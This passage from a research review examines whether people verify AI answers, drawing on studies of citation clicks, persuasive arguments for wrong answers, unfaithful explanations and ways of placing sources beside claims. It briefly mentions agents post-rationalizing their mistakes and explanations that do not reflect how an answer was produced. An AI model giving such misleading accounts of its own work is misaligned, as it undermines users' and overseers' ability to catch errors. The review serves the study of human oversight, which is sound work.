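People check sources even less in ordinary use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the March 2025 browsing data of 900 US adults. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary with links to its sources. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an overview, and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without an overview, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

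The 1% figure may be slightly too low. The researchers recorded at most three sources for each overview and counted a click only if the source was the next page visited. They also collected the search pages in April, after some of the overviews may have changed. Even if people clicked several times as often, they would leave most citations unopened. The data don't cover newer agents or questions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

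Participants in the Theta experiment clicked on a link for about 26% of the answers that included links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked, even though they had been told they could, the questions were hard, and they had no other way to look anything up. Links may therefore help less in daily life, where people seldom open them, than they did in the experiment.

Among people who received a wrong answer with links, those who clicked were more likely to give the right answer, but most still got it wrong. 37.0% of those who clicked were right, compared with 24.2% of those who did not. When no links were available, 19.5% were right. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links themselves may not account for the whole difference.

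Long reports make checking harder. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, studied more than 200,000 queries to two research tools from the Allen Institute for AI. One of them, ScholarQA, writes reports in expandable sections, and clicking a citation shows excerpts from the paper that support the claim. Users clicked on this evidence 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first, so some people learn to check.

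The other tool, PaperFinder, lists papers with a short summary of why each is relevant. Over the same number of queries, clicks through to the papers fell by 24%. Haddad and colleagues think experienced users found enough information in the list. Users may also have stopped checking the summaries because they had come to trust them. The logs don't show which explanation is right.

ScholarQA's readers also opened sections out of order in 52.4% of reports and skipped the introduction 43% of the time, so they would often miss a warning that appears only there. In the Theta experiment, people who opened links spent about a minute longer on each question. If each citation took that long to check, a report with 60 citations would take an extra hour.

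An engineer reviewing an agent's trace has a similar problem, with dozens of tool calls to check instead of citations. None of these studies measured how well people find mistakes in traces.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

An explanation can persuade people even when they know the subject well. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* with common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each of 100 questions, GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against one right answer and one wrong answer. People then rated how plausible each answer was on a 5-point scale.

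An argument in favour of a wrong answer raised its rating by 0.47 points on questions about social situations and by 0.45 on general questions. Surprisingly, an argument in favour of a right answer lowered its rating, by 0.26 and 0.44 points. The researchers suggest that people who see someone argue for the obvious begin to wonder whether it is obvious. These changes made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how much higher people rated the right answers, on average:

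| Arguments shown | Social situations | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| For and against | 0.97 | 1.46 |

People still rated the right answers higher in every case. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants, so some of the change may be due to differences between the groups.

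Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people to rate their trust in answers to 40 test questions; 30 of the answers were wrong. After each rating, participants said what they had based it on. When they relied on the explanation, as they did about 65% of the time, trust averaged 4.59 out of 7 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47.

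Fan and colleagues conclude that knowledge made people more sensitive to errors. But people who relied on what they knew trusted wrong answers about as much as others did, and differed mainly in trusting right answers more. The researchers also designed the explanations to persuade and discarded those that seemed least trustworthy, so the results show a worst case rather than what normally happens.

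Herrewijnen and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that people find self-explanations persuasive even when the model is wrong. But neither study used self-explanations, because the researchers chose the answers and had a model argue for them, regardless of what it would have answered. The results show that a model can argue well for a wrong answer, which is also what an agent does when it post-rationalizes a mistake.

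People also have trouble telling whether an explanation is faithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a study by Sharma and colleagues (2024) in which users trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with faithful ones when they saw the two kinds separately.

Palod and colleagues showed people answers from the model DeepSeek R1 with either R1's own written reasoning or an explanation that a different model had written afterwards. In 56.5% of cases, people said R1's reasoning helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The figure was 83.0% for the other model's explanation, even though that model had played no part in producing the answer. R1's reasoning may not have been faithful either, but it was at least in the context when R1 wrote its answer.

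### Arguments on both sides

That experiment mainly tested which kinds of explanation help people detect mistakes. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems came from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, so most could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

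| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The argument for the answer made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as explanations did in the Theta experiment. Arguments on both sides led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The summary did too, by smaller margins, according to Palod and colleagues' figures, although they say that only the arguments on both sides had this effect.

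They also conclude that explanations create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Yet this share was highest for people who saw no explanation (47.3%) and lowest for those who saw both sides (40.9%). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The approach is promising but needs a much larger test.

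In the common-sense experiment, by contrast, arguments on both sides narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. The two results may be compatible. People who could not solve an exam problem had little basis for judging the answer, and an objection could draw their attention to a real mistake. People judging everyday situations already had good instincts, and the arguments mostly interfered with them.

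For the leave question, the agent could write that the January 2026 policy allows 5 days after 12 months, but that the 2023 policy says unused leave expires. An employee who noticed the dates would see why the 2026 rule applies, but one who missed them might doubt the correct answer.

### Readers who know the subject

A doctor may see through a medical explanation that a lay reader finds convincing because of its technical language. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should collect and report the judgments of experts and lay readers separately. In the exam experiment, people said how familiar each problem was before they saw the AI's answer. These are their rates of correct judgments:

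| Participant's view of the problem | No explanation | Summary of reasoning | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 79.2% | 61.5% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 51.8% | 64.0% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 57.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best without any explanation, and they seemed to do worse when shown arguments on both sides. This fits the common-sense results. But each group made only about 200 judgments in total, and splitting those judgments three ways leaves small samples. People who claimed to know the answer also had to write it down before seeing the AI's, which may have helped them stick to it.

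Familiarity with an exam problem is a weak substitute for professional expertise. Fan and colleagues found that explanations of wrong answers more easily persuaded people with less formal education, and that people trusted wrong answers about a point less on easy questions than on hard ones. Neither study compared specialists with lay readers on the specialists' own subject. An HR officer who knows the current policy would probably reject "No [P2]" at once, however good the explanation, but the employee asked the agent because she did not know the policy.

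### Putting the evidence beside the claim

If few people open sources, a product can bring the sources to them. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested four ways of doing this with 372 people who used a chatbot to write a short essay on a policy question. Every version gave the title, website and a short text excerpt for each source. They differed in where this information appeared:

- in a list that stayed hidden until the user opened it;
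- in a card that popped up when the user pointed at a citation;
- in a list at the end of each answer;
- in a sidebar, with each source next to the sentence that cited it.

The pop-up cards let people check a source easily without losing their place. As the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar scored higher than the others on critical thinking and on combining evidence from several sources. He and Liu scored the essays with an automated assessment. Participants had to cite at least four sources to finish the task, so they had more reason than most readers to look at the sources. The scores measure the quality of the essays, not whether people noticed false or unsupported claims.

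A product could also mark the claims that deserve doubt. Kim and colleagues report that highlighting uncertain parts of an answer, or expressing uncertainty in words, has helped in some studies but not in others. According to Palod and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that showing confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's actual reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell which answers with the same score were wrong.

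Marking sentences that the cited page does not support would give readers more precise information than a score for the whole answer. But a judge model would have to identify those sentences, and such models can be too lenient with long reports, so readers who relied on the marks could miss unsupported sentences.
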